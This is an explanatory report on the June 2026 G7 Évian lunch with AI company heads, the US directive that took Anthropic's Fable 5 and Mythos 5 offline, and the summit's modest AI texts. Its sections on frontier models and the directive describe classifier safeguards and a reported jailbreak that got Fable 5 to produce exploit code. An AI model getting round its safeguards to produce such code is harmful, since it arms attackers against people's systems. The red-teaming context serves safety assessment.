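# The G7 Leaders' Lunch with AI Company Heads at Évian, June 2026

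## The G7, frontier AI models and the June 2026 shutdown

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the heads of about a dozen technology companies joined Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and other leaders at a working lunch on artificial intelligence. Working lunches are closed to the press, and no record of what the leaders say is published. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Five days earlier, the US government had issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide. After the shutdown, discussions at Évian were largely about who sets the rules for such models and who may use them.

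### How the G7 works

The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held its first summit in 1975, after the oil shock. The group has no legal status and no permanent secretariat, the Banque de France (2026) explains. The presidency rotates among the seven each year, and the country holding it hosts the summit, provides the resources for the group's work and sets its broad priorities. France took over from Canada in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. The European Union has taken part since 1977. It attends every summit, but as a bloc of 27 countries it does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency, the Malay Mail (2026) noted. The host can also invite outsiders to parts of a summit. France's partner countries for Évian were Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea.

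The G7 has no founding treaty, so it cannot pass laws, fine members or compel companies to act. It usually produces a leaders' statement, which expresses shared political intent but is not legally binding, and each government decides whether to act on it. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), a paper for the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, put members' average compliance with their AI promises at 92%, against 78% for G7 promises on all subjects. The AI figure is weak evidence because it rests on four assessed promises out of the 57 that the paper lists for the summits of 2018 to 2024. One of the four, which received a perfect score, was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". It has also become harder for the leaders to agree on joint texts. Évian was the second summit in a row to end without a final joint communiqué, according to the Council on Foreign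 Relations, though the leaders did issue separate statements on single subjects.

### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The strongest ones in June 2026 were very good at finding mistakes in software, a skill that worried governments more than most.

Any large program contains unnoticed errors. Those that let an outsider read private data or take over a machine are called vulnerabilities. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while attackers look for them to write exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of them. The work is the same until the vulnerability is found, so a model that speeds it up helps both groups. A developer therefore cannot easily block attackers' requests without also blocking many of the defenders' requests.

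Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). From April it offered a preview only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing. This is a form of structured access, in which approved users work with a model under conditions while the developer keeps the model itself. About 150 organisations received the preview and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Finding these flaws greatly helped defenders, but an attacker with the same tool might have found many of them first.

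On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 was the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. They stepped in, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Getting round such safeguards is called "jailbreaking". A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole range. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks altogether.

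Because the two versions shared one underlying model, these safeguards were the main barrier keeping the public from the hacking capabilities that Anthropic reserved for Glasswing. A flaw in them was therefore more serious than it would have been in a weaker system.

### The G7's work on AI before Évian

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, and by Kirton's count 21 of those 24 commitments dealt with risks. Little followed until the 2023 Hiroshima summit, where the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. This Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and, later, a framework for companies to report how they assess and reduce risks. When Canada held the presidency again in 2025, the G7 shifted its emphasis to getting businesses and public services to use AI. The leaders' statement from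 that year's Kananaskis summit was titled "AI for Prosperity", and only eight of its 47 commitments mentioned any risk.

The digital ministers took much the same approach when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026, less than three weeks before the lunch. In their ministerial declaration, they acknowledged that "malicious actors" might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and they promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these dangers. They praised a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting framework and agreed to begin discussing how to make countries' risk assessment methods easier to compare. They also announced a tool to measure small firms' readiness for AI and endorsed a common vocabulary for describing how open AI models are. The UK government's notice of the declaration (2026) listed its first subject as "AI safety", while the ministers' own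 heading was "Promoting Secure AI". The declaration did not address the possibility that one member might cut the others off from a model, as the United States did two weeks later.

### The June 12 directive

A test at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the shutdown. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed the sequence for Fortune from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the concern applied to the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic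 90 minutes to repair the weakness or withdraw the models.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations Anthropic had let into Glasswing. It is hard to say how much the Amazon finding mattered by itself. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials had helped to test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, which counts against the idea that the government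 had long meant to step in.

The June 12 directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on the voluntary vetting of advanced models. Lutnick relied on export controls, the national rules on which goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. His letter was what officials call an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. Anthropic would need one before any export or transfer of Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

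Two definitions in the export rules extended the order to people inside the United States. The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. They also treat releasing controlled technology to such a person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer working on a temporary visa at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, just as it applied to a customer in Paris.

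Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence, which concerned a possible jailbreak. The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign service that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have had some of Mythos 5's capabilities for the price of a subscription. Neither explains why the restriction covered allies. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

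The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software of this kind is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, as Mayer Brown pointed out. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considered the government's best reply, which is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The difficulty with this reply is that the deemed-export rule already excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though an engineer can work back from it to the original code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada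 challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

### Why Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone

On its face, the directive allowed Anthropic to keep serving American users. But it took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later explained. Payment cards and location data could not distinguish a foreign student in Boston from an American one, and each mistake risked a penalty. Both models were offline worldwide by ten o'clock that evening. Anthropic's older models, which the letter did not cover, remained available.

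Anthropic complied but objected in a statement that night, calling the affair a misunderstanding. It said that the reported weakness was narrow, that the flaws it had exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow case set a standard that, if applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

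Anthropic had commercial reasons to play the weakness down, since its newest products were offline and it was preparing a stock market listing. Its first account did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had both found a flaw and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The company disclosed this in a fuller account on 30 June, and said that every other model it tried, including several older and much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the incident exposed a gap in the safeguards but gave away nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with the company in an open letter on 14 June and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

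### Where the talks stood on 17 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials, online or in person, almost every day after the order. On Monday 15 June they held talks with the Commerce Department in Washington, and Lutnick, already at the summit in France, joined by phone. The Deep Dive reported in *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* that the department was willing to let Fable 5 return to consumers once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can yet build. By Tuesday the two reporters understood that this round of talks had ended without agreement and the controls were still in force.

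Trump sounded more cheerful at the summit the next day. Asked about the negotiations, he said, "Going fine, I think it's going fine," and turned for confirmation to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who repeated, "Going fine" (Quartz, 2026). Both models were still offline. Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July, a few days after the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

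## Who attended the lunch and how it ran

France had planned the lunch before Washington acted against Anthropic. The French presidential office released a guest list that included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on the morning of 12 June, about 13 hours before Lutnick's letter reached the company. Their companies had confirmed they would attend, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence". In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), Kirton counted the lunch as the second time G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session. The first was at Deauville in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited the heads of internet companies.

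### Leaders and officials

All seven G7 leaders attended: Macron, Trump, Keir Starmer of the United Kingdom, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Sanae Takaichi of Japan and Mark Carney of Canada. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and European Council President António Costa attended for the European Union, as the news agency IANS (2026) reported. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026), dated 13 June, mistakenly names Shigeru Ishiba as Japan's leader. Takaichi was prime minister, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes her remarks in its official summary, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

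The leaders of the five partner countries joined them: Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt, Narendra Modi of India, William Ruto of Kenya and Lee Jae-myung of South Korea. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, said all the G7 and partner leaders had taken part. The Toronto list also includes the leaders of Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates and the heads of three international organisations, but they were probably guests at the wider summit rather than the lunch. Macron said the Gulf leaders came for talks on Iran and Volodymyr Zelenskyy for talks on Ukraine. India's public broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), reported that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD attended a different session and described the lunch as a meeting of members, partners and company heads.

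Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amazon's chief executive had warned Bessent about Fable 5, and Lutnick had sent the June 12 directive. Amodei, whose company was negotiating with Lutnick's department, was also at the lunch.

### The company representatives

Twelve companies took part.

| Representative | Company | Country | Main business |
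|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | United States | Frontier models |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | United States | Frontier models |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American-owned) | Frontier models |
| Alexandr Wang | Meta | United States | Social media and AI models |
| Marc Benioff | Salesforce | United States | Business software |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral AI | France | General-purpose language models |
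| Aidan Gomez | Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses |
| Robin Rombach | Black Forest Labs | Germany | Image generation |
| Victor Riparbelli | Synthesia | United Kingdom | AI-generated video |
| Uljan Sharka | Domyn | Italy | Models for regulated industries |
| Pratyush Kumar | Sarvam AI | India | Models for Indian languages |
| Ren Ito | Sakana AI | Japan | AI research and models |

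Reports differ on how many company heads attended. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* reported 11 chief executives in the room, Macron said "around a dozen" and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) said "more than a dozen". Twelve is the best-supported number, because the Japanese ministry named all 12 companies after the event and The National (2026) reported 12 invitations. The figure of 11 may come from a list, labelled "non-exhaustive", that Reuters' Michel Rose published before the summit, which had 11 names and omitted Domyn. The Associated Press named only ten companies, including Domyn, which is too few to support its higher total.

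Sources also disagree about who the Indian guest was. The National expected Sarvam AI co-founder Vivek Raghavan, but his fellow co-founder Kumar is more likely to have attended. Kumar is on both Rose's list and one that the White House circulated, and IANS reported that he took part. Infinity Compliance's *Sarvam AI's Pratyush Kumar joins AI executive huddle with G7 leaders* describes the White House list, which also lists Ito for Sakana AI. Not every guest ran a company; Wang, for example, is Meta's chief AI officer.

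Every G7 country had at least one company at the lunch, but India was the only partner country with one. Five of the 12 companies were American or American-owned, including all three that represented the frontier laboratories.

### Seating, timing and order of speaking

The lunch was the last session of the summit. It began at 1:55 p.m. and ran for about 110 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. POLITICO put it at more than two hours, perhaps counting arrivals and photographs. Fourteen leaders and 12 company representatives had places, so an equal share of the time was about four minutes each. That left little room for bargaining, and accounts cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* described a conversation rather than a negotiation.

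A photograph in Axios' *New global order* (2026) shows Trump with Altman on his right and Hassabis on his left, and Macron, the host, between Amodei and Benioff. El-Sisi sat on Altman's other side, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Amodei, whose company Washington had just penalised, was across the table from Trump, who sat between two of Amodei's main competitors.

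Altman attracted the most attention. Axios reported that ministers strained to see him as he came in, and that he and Trump seemed to be joking as the session began. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first of the company heads to speak. He also met separately with many of the national leaders, who told him repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Their concern was understandable, because customers around the world had lost access to two models overnight that week. Amodei and Wang got similar attention, posing for official photographs with Macron in front of a French flag.

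### What they discussed

The main subject was common standards for frontier models. Amodei and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to shape the standards, while Altman proposed an international forum. Gomez told the Associated Press that the group had heard "a number of proposals" and that "the consensus was we need something".

The three laboratory heads all argued that governments had little time. People familiar with the talks told Manthorpe (2026), in *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, that Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything within one to two years, and that Hassabis gave a range of three to five years. Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in another year or two. They described national security dangers: cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear weapons and warfare. They barely mentioned jobs or inequality, the effects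 of AI that many voters would feel first.

Several leaders were more concerned about access. Modi argued that democratic countries must be able to use models that help them protect critical systems against cyberattacks, according to the Indian government's summary on PMIndia (2026). Von der Leyen told the lunch that it was in Europe's and America's "mutual interest" for European citizens and companies to use the best models safely. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that agreed standards would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", as reported in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. The idea appears to be that Washington would have less reason to cut off countries that applied the same tests and safeguards as the United States.

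China came up several times, according to notes that one participant shared with POLITICO. Some attendees feared that its energy supply would help it catch up, because training and running large models takes a lot of electricity. Riparbelli said afterwards that the G7 countries and their allies had to "band together" to win the race. Gomez told the gathering that democracies should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first. This was an argument about China, which holds second place, and also an argument for companies like Cohere, whose models compete with those of the leading American companies.

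The session also covered children's safety. Macron put it first when he summarised the discussion, and Takaichi closed her remarks with it. Starmer said that governments had to protect children and free speech while advancing AI, and that if they failed, "we will lose the consent of the public". Takaichi also raised the security of banks, telecommunications and power supplies, and Modi called for cooperation against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). In his full speech, published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2026), he recommended digital watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated material.

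The Anthropic shutdown came up only indirectly. When POLITICO asked Mensch whether the group had discussed it, he answered, "No, it wasn't addressed head-on." He said they had approached it through the interdependence of supply chains. Countries depend on one another for chips, equipment, energy and software, and Mensch told the leaders that preserving this dependence would keep the world economy stable. Manthorpe's sources also said nobody mentioned the shutdown directly.

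Macron's public comments could be consistent with this, though they seem at first to contradict it. When a reporter asked whether France and other countries had requested access to Anthropic's models, he said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and he called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He could have made the plea in general terms at the lunch, or made it to Trump elsewhere, since he also mentioned many discussions with the US administration. European officials had a practical reason for restraint in front of Trump. The National wrote that they were expected to avoid the feud and lobby for Europe to become a trusted partner, and its diplomatic sources described the talks on sharing models as "delicate and evolving".

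### Trump's remarks

Only fragments of what Trump said at the lunch have been reported. Two people who were there told POLITICO that he mentioned his uncle, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and digressed to talk about the recent ceasefire deal with Iran. Nobody has reported him responding to the proposals for a coalition or a forum.

Trump was enthusiastic in public. "We had a great meeting on AI," he told reporters after the lunch. He said "all the top people" had been there and that the United States was number one in the field "by a lot". At his closing press conference he called AI "the biggest thing ever" and said, "It's both great and could be bad." He thought people had to be very careful with it, and repeated that the United States was ahead of China. According to the transcript *President Trump speaks at G7 Summit in France* (2026), he also said his government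 was letting AI companies build their own power plants because the electricity grid was old.

In these remarks, a president who had generally favoured light regulation showed some concern about risk. He did not mention shared standards or access for allies, so claims that Washington was willing to lead a common effort rest on other people's accounts of the meeting and on the presence of three of his cabinet members.

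### How the details came out

Almost everything known about the session comes from people who took part or who spoke for those who did. OpenAI was the most forthcoming company. It released excerpts from Altman's speech, and Lehane gave his briefing on the record. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) drew on the excerpts. Anthropic declined to comment to CNBC, the American business news channel. CNBC's account of the coalition proposal came from people who asked not to be named. The governments of Japan and India published summaries only of what their own leaders said.

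| Source | What it supplied | What the speakers had reason to stress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's briefing and excerpts, in Semafor, Axios and The Star | Altman's speech, his place as first company speaker, support for a standards forum | The success of Altman's own proposal |
| Anonymous sources to CNBC, in The Next Web | The coalition proposal and Carney's support for it | Unclear, as their employers are unknown |
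| Remarks that Axios confirmed | Quotations from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | The companies' sense of public duty |
| Five attendees, in POLITICO | The mood, the talk of China, Trump's asides | Mixed: Mensch, for one, competes with the American laboratories |
| People familiar with the talks, in Manthorpe | Timelines, security fears, disagreements among the companies | Unclear |
| Macron's press conference | Children's safety, common standards, plans for September | A successful summit under French leadership |

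POLITICO's account of how the lunch went is the strongest, because it draws on five people who were in the room and quotes two of them by name. It also presents the meeting as more harmonious than other accounts do, whereas Manthorpe reported that the company heads "diverged sharply" over who should control access. Both can be right, because the participants agreed that democracies needed common standards, which committed them to little, but disagreed about who should write those standards and what they should allow.

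Manthorpe also wrote that Altman "rejected" Amodei's call for democracies to control access, and quoted Altman's line that "we must err toward human liberty". If Altman did speak before the other company heads, the two men probably arrived with conflicting positions and set them out in turn, rather than Altman responding to what Amodei had just said.

The reports on Carney also need care, because in each one he supports the proposal that the source chose to describe. CNBC's sources said he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition of the kind Amodei and Hassabis wanted. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, the international body he chaired from 2011 to 2018. He may well have said both, since the United States could lead a forum. His office did not respond when CNBC asked for comment.

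## What the leaders signed and what Macron announced

The leaders adopted nine written statements at Évian, none of them devoted to AI. At his closing press conference, Macron announced a plan for democracies to cooperate on frontier models, but the plan is not in any of the nine statements.

### The nine statements

A summit release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) lists the subjects of the nine texts: economic growth, geopolitics, critical minerals, development partnerships, children's safety online, drug trafficking, migrant smuggling, Ebola and cancer. The G7 leaders all backed every text, while the five partner countries could choose which to support. All five endorsed the text on children, but only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea endorsed the one on growth, which contains the main passage on AI. India, whose prime minister had argued at the lunch for access to the best models,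 did not endorse the growth text.

A year earlier, the G7 (2025) had issued a separate statement on AI of more than 1,800 words. In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2026) counted 172 commitments at Évian, of which only ten were on AI, all about children's safety. The leaders did not reaffirm the 70 commitments on AI and quantum computing that they had made in 2025.

There are two explanations for this. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France built the agenda around subjects that Washington was willing to discuss, and left out broad regulation of digital technology, climate change and the future of world trade. Kirton puts more weight on the June 12 directive, and suggests that the leaders made no general commitments on AI because the United States was still working out its own position on common rules.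 Lack of time is a weaker explanation, because the leaders could change a text quickly when they all agreed. Trump announced his peace deal with Iran on the eve of the summit, and they still welcomed it in their statement on geopolitics.

### The paragraph on frontier models

The main AI passage is in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which is mostly about energy, supply chains and trade imbalances. The passage is three sentences long, a little over 100 words.

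In the opening sentence, the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, "including in the financial sector", and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. The ministers are to do this with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. The leaders cite the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models as their reason. Finance is a sensible place to start, because an attack on one bank can quickly affect others. As von der Leyen said at the lunch, "our financial systems are interconnected". But finance ministers and central bankers do not normally decide how companies test or release AI models. The leaders gave no task in this paragraph to the digital ministers, who had discussed AI risks in May.

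The leaders then ask the G7 cyber expert group, which works on cybersecurity in the financial sector, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They refer to "recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models", which could mean the models' hacking abilities, the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or both. This is as close as they come to mentioning Anthropic. The request includes the words "as appropriate", so the group can decide how much to do. The leaders do not specify what kind of information the group should share. Warning another country's banks about a specific flaw that a model has found would be far more useful and sensitive than circulating general advice.

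Finally, the leaders "encourage further dialogue" between cybersecurity agencies and the relevant institutions "in existing G7 groups". This assigns no tasks and creates no new body, and the whole passage sets no deadline or reporting requirement. In the same paragraph, the leaders use firmer language about quantum technology, saying they "remain committed to securing quantum supply chains".

Other phrases in the statement could be applied to the shutdown, but they appear in passages on other subjects. The G7 leaders call on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" in a passage about energy and other commodities, though the phrase sounds like a complaint about the June 12 directive. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and to address "the risk of technology leakage". Both aims appear in a passage on unfair trade practices and industrial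 overcapacity, complaints that the G7 usually directs at China. A European official could still quote the first aim against Washington, and an American official could quote the second to defend it.

News reports made the AI paragraph sound stronger than it is. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), which drew on Reuters, reported that the leaders had "pledged closer coordination" on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The text does say that ministers are to work "in coordination with" supervisors and companies, but only on a discussion about the economy, and it does not commit the governments to common rules for AI models. The same report says the leaders asked officials to assess the effects of frontier models, but the text asks them only to discuss these effects, which they could do without reaching a finding. MLex's headline, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator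 coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), is more accurate.

The leaders only discussed the trusted partners scheme, the reported plan to let selected allies use restricted American models, and it is not in any of the statements. The techpartner.news report mentions it in the same sentence as the pledge, so a hurried reader could easily think the leaders had adopted it.

### Children's safety and "impartial evaluations"

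The G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors has much more to do with AI, although it concerns only people under 18. It covers chatbots, AI-generated images and video, and research into how AI affects children.

The leaders recognise that chatbots can harm children's well-being and safety. They consider it "important" for companies to switch on child safety settings by default, including parental controls and age checks. They also support the industry's "ongoing efforts" to help children tell real images and video from artificial ones, but do not require companies to label anything.

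The leaders' language is much firmer on sexual abuse. They are "strongly committed to prohibiting" child sexual abuse material and criminal activity involving intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. They say companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures" and call the ban a "non-negotiable principle" in developing AI, but add that countries will act according to their own laws and circumstances. Chatham House described the measures asked of industry as "essentially voluntary", which is fair for most of the text. The leaders set one useful deadline, asking their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

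This call is also the source of a phrase that can mislead readers about what the G7 agreed on frontier models. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, an analysis for the G7 Research Group, Bitter (2026) wrote that the leaders "unanimously agreed" to share data and to have "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. He placed this next to the request to the cyber expert group, in a discussion of access to American frontier models, so a reader would naturally conclude that the G7 had agreed to test such models together.

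Bitter's quotation cuts off the original sentence just before the words "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety", which limit the purpose of the evaluations and standards. The leaders also said only that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from these evaluations and standards, and did not promise to set them up. A little further on, they do promise to work with others "to support this research and evaluations", but that commitment is about children.

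The work could still have wider use, because many chatbots run on frontier models and governments that learn to compare one kind of test may find it easier to compare others. But testing whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself requires different methods and experts from testing whether a model can hack a bank. The dispute between Anthropic and Washington was about the second kind of test, and the leaders adopted no common standard for it.

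The leaders' call on cancer, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, also supports using AI "where appropriate" to help combine clinical, genetic and imaging data, a use unrelated to who controls frontier models.

### Macron's announcement of a platform

Macron went much further when he spoke to reporters after the lunch. He said governments had to regulate frontier models better to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. But he added that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies", a fairly clear reference to the American restrictions.

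Macron then described "a platform for discussion and cooperation between a number of democracies". He said its members would set common standards and share what they learned about AI's effects on cybersecurity and broader security, so that they could find the right response. Ministers would meet in September to "finalize this work", and several leaders would also meet. He presented the plan as a step beyond the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier initiative that France and Canada had backed and the OECD hosts.

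"This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. It is not clear how much the others had agreed to. Macron did not say which democracies would belong, whether the companies would have a role, or whether a country that met the standards would get access to American models. He read out the titles of the nine statements and stressed that they were "all unanimous", but he claimed a "broad consensus" on international cooperation on AI.

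Other governments' accounts do not confirm the platform. The Canadian release reports that leaders and companies "discussed the importance of a robust, coordinated approach" to the risks of AI, then describes Carney's own priorities, including AI sovereignty. It does not mention a platform or a September meeting, although its section on minerals is detailed enough to name the companies in each mining deal. The summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not mention them either, but this omission is weaker evidence because the summary covers little apart from Takaichi's own remarks, which included a plan to hold an AI summit in Japan. Trump, whose agreement mattered most, did not mention shared standards in his public comments that day.

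In a written text at Évian, the leaders created a platform for critical minerals. Kirton lists it among three new bodies for officials, and the other two deal with drug trafficking through ports. Macron said the minerals text came with 195 projects and €64 billion in joint investment. The AI platform, by contrast, had no text, budget or list of members.

Most likely, the leaders supported the general idea of working together, and Macron gave it a name and a date in his announcement. He had just chaired the session and spoke in public, where any of the others could have contradicted him. Cohere's chief executive also came away thinking that the group agreed it needed something. Macron's announcement committed France, which could call ministers together as the G7's president, but it did not commit the United States. The ministers' meeting would be the first chance to find out whether the other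 governments understood the agreement as he did.

### What a G7 promise is worth

People who argue that G7 promises matter usually cite compliance scores from the G7 Research Group, a volunteer network of scholars, students and professionals. Its scores are 92% for promises on AI and 78% across all subjects.

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, set out the method. The group selects some of the promises from a summit, 20 out of 148 in this case. Its analysts then search government documents and news reports for what each of the seven countries and the European Union did in the following year. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The group averages the eight scores and converts them to a percentage, with +1 equal to 100%, 0 equal to 50%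 and −1 equal to 0%. For example, six members scored +1 on a promise to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is 0.75, or 88%.

Any member that makes only partial progress still contributes 50%, so a figure of 88% does not mean that members did 88% of what they had promised. The method also does not show whether governments acted because of the summit. Most of them would probably have spent money on helping small firms use AI anyway.

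The figures also depend on which promises are counted and how. The overall figure of 78% comes from 800 assessed commitments, about a tenth of all those the leaders have made since 1975. Kirton notes that it falls to 71% if every year counts equally, because the few promises assessed from the early summits scored very badly. The AI figure is even less stable, since it is based on four scores that range from 75% to 100%. In an article published the day before the lunch, Kirton put compliance with AI and quantum commitments at 74%. *G7 France*, the research group's book for the summit, also gives 74%, based on 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects in general. By that measure, members keep their technology promises slightly less often than their other promises.

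The wording of individual promises is more informative than the averages.

| What the leaders promised | Summit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | Hiroshima, 2023 | 100% |
| "Continue to explore" ways to advance work on AI | Biarritz, 2019 | 100% |
| "Aim to rally" partners around a shared approach to AI | Cornwall, 2021 | 94% |
| Keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | Kananaskis, 2025 | 88% |
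| Promote retraining for workers who need new skills | Charlevoix, 2018 | 75% |
| "Foster a common understanding" of repression across borders | Kananaskis, 2025 | 56% |
| Write a roadmap with minimum criteria for critical minerals markets | Kananaskis, 2025 | 31% |

No member fully complied with the minerals roadmap commitment, which called for a specific document with specific contents. Members did much better on promises to explore a subject or rally support, since almost any activity would count. But France, Germany and Italy all scored −1 on the promise to foster a common understanding, even though it was also vague.

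G7 members are unlikely to ignore AI, so they should score well on the Évian paragraph if the research group assesses it. Finance ministers meet regularly and could "further discuss" AI by putting it on the agenda of one meeting. The cyber expert group could circulate a short paper on best practices. Each member could then earn full marks without any model becoming safer or any ally gaining access to one.

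The Hiroshima AI Process is the best argument for taking such a modest request seriously, because it also began as an instruction to hold discussions and produced a code of conduct. However, the leaders at Hiroshima wanted a dedicated group to hold those discussions by the end of the year. The leaders at Évian left AI to existing groups and set a date only for the review of children's safety.

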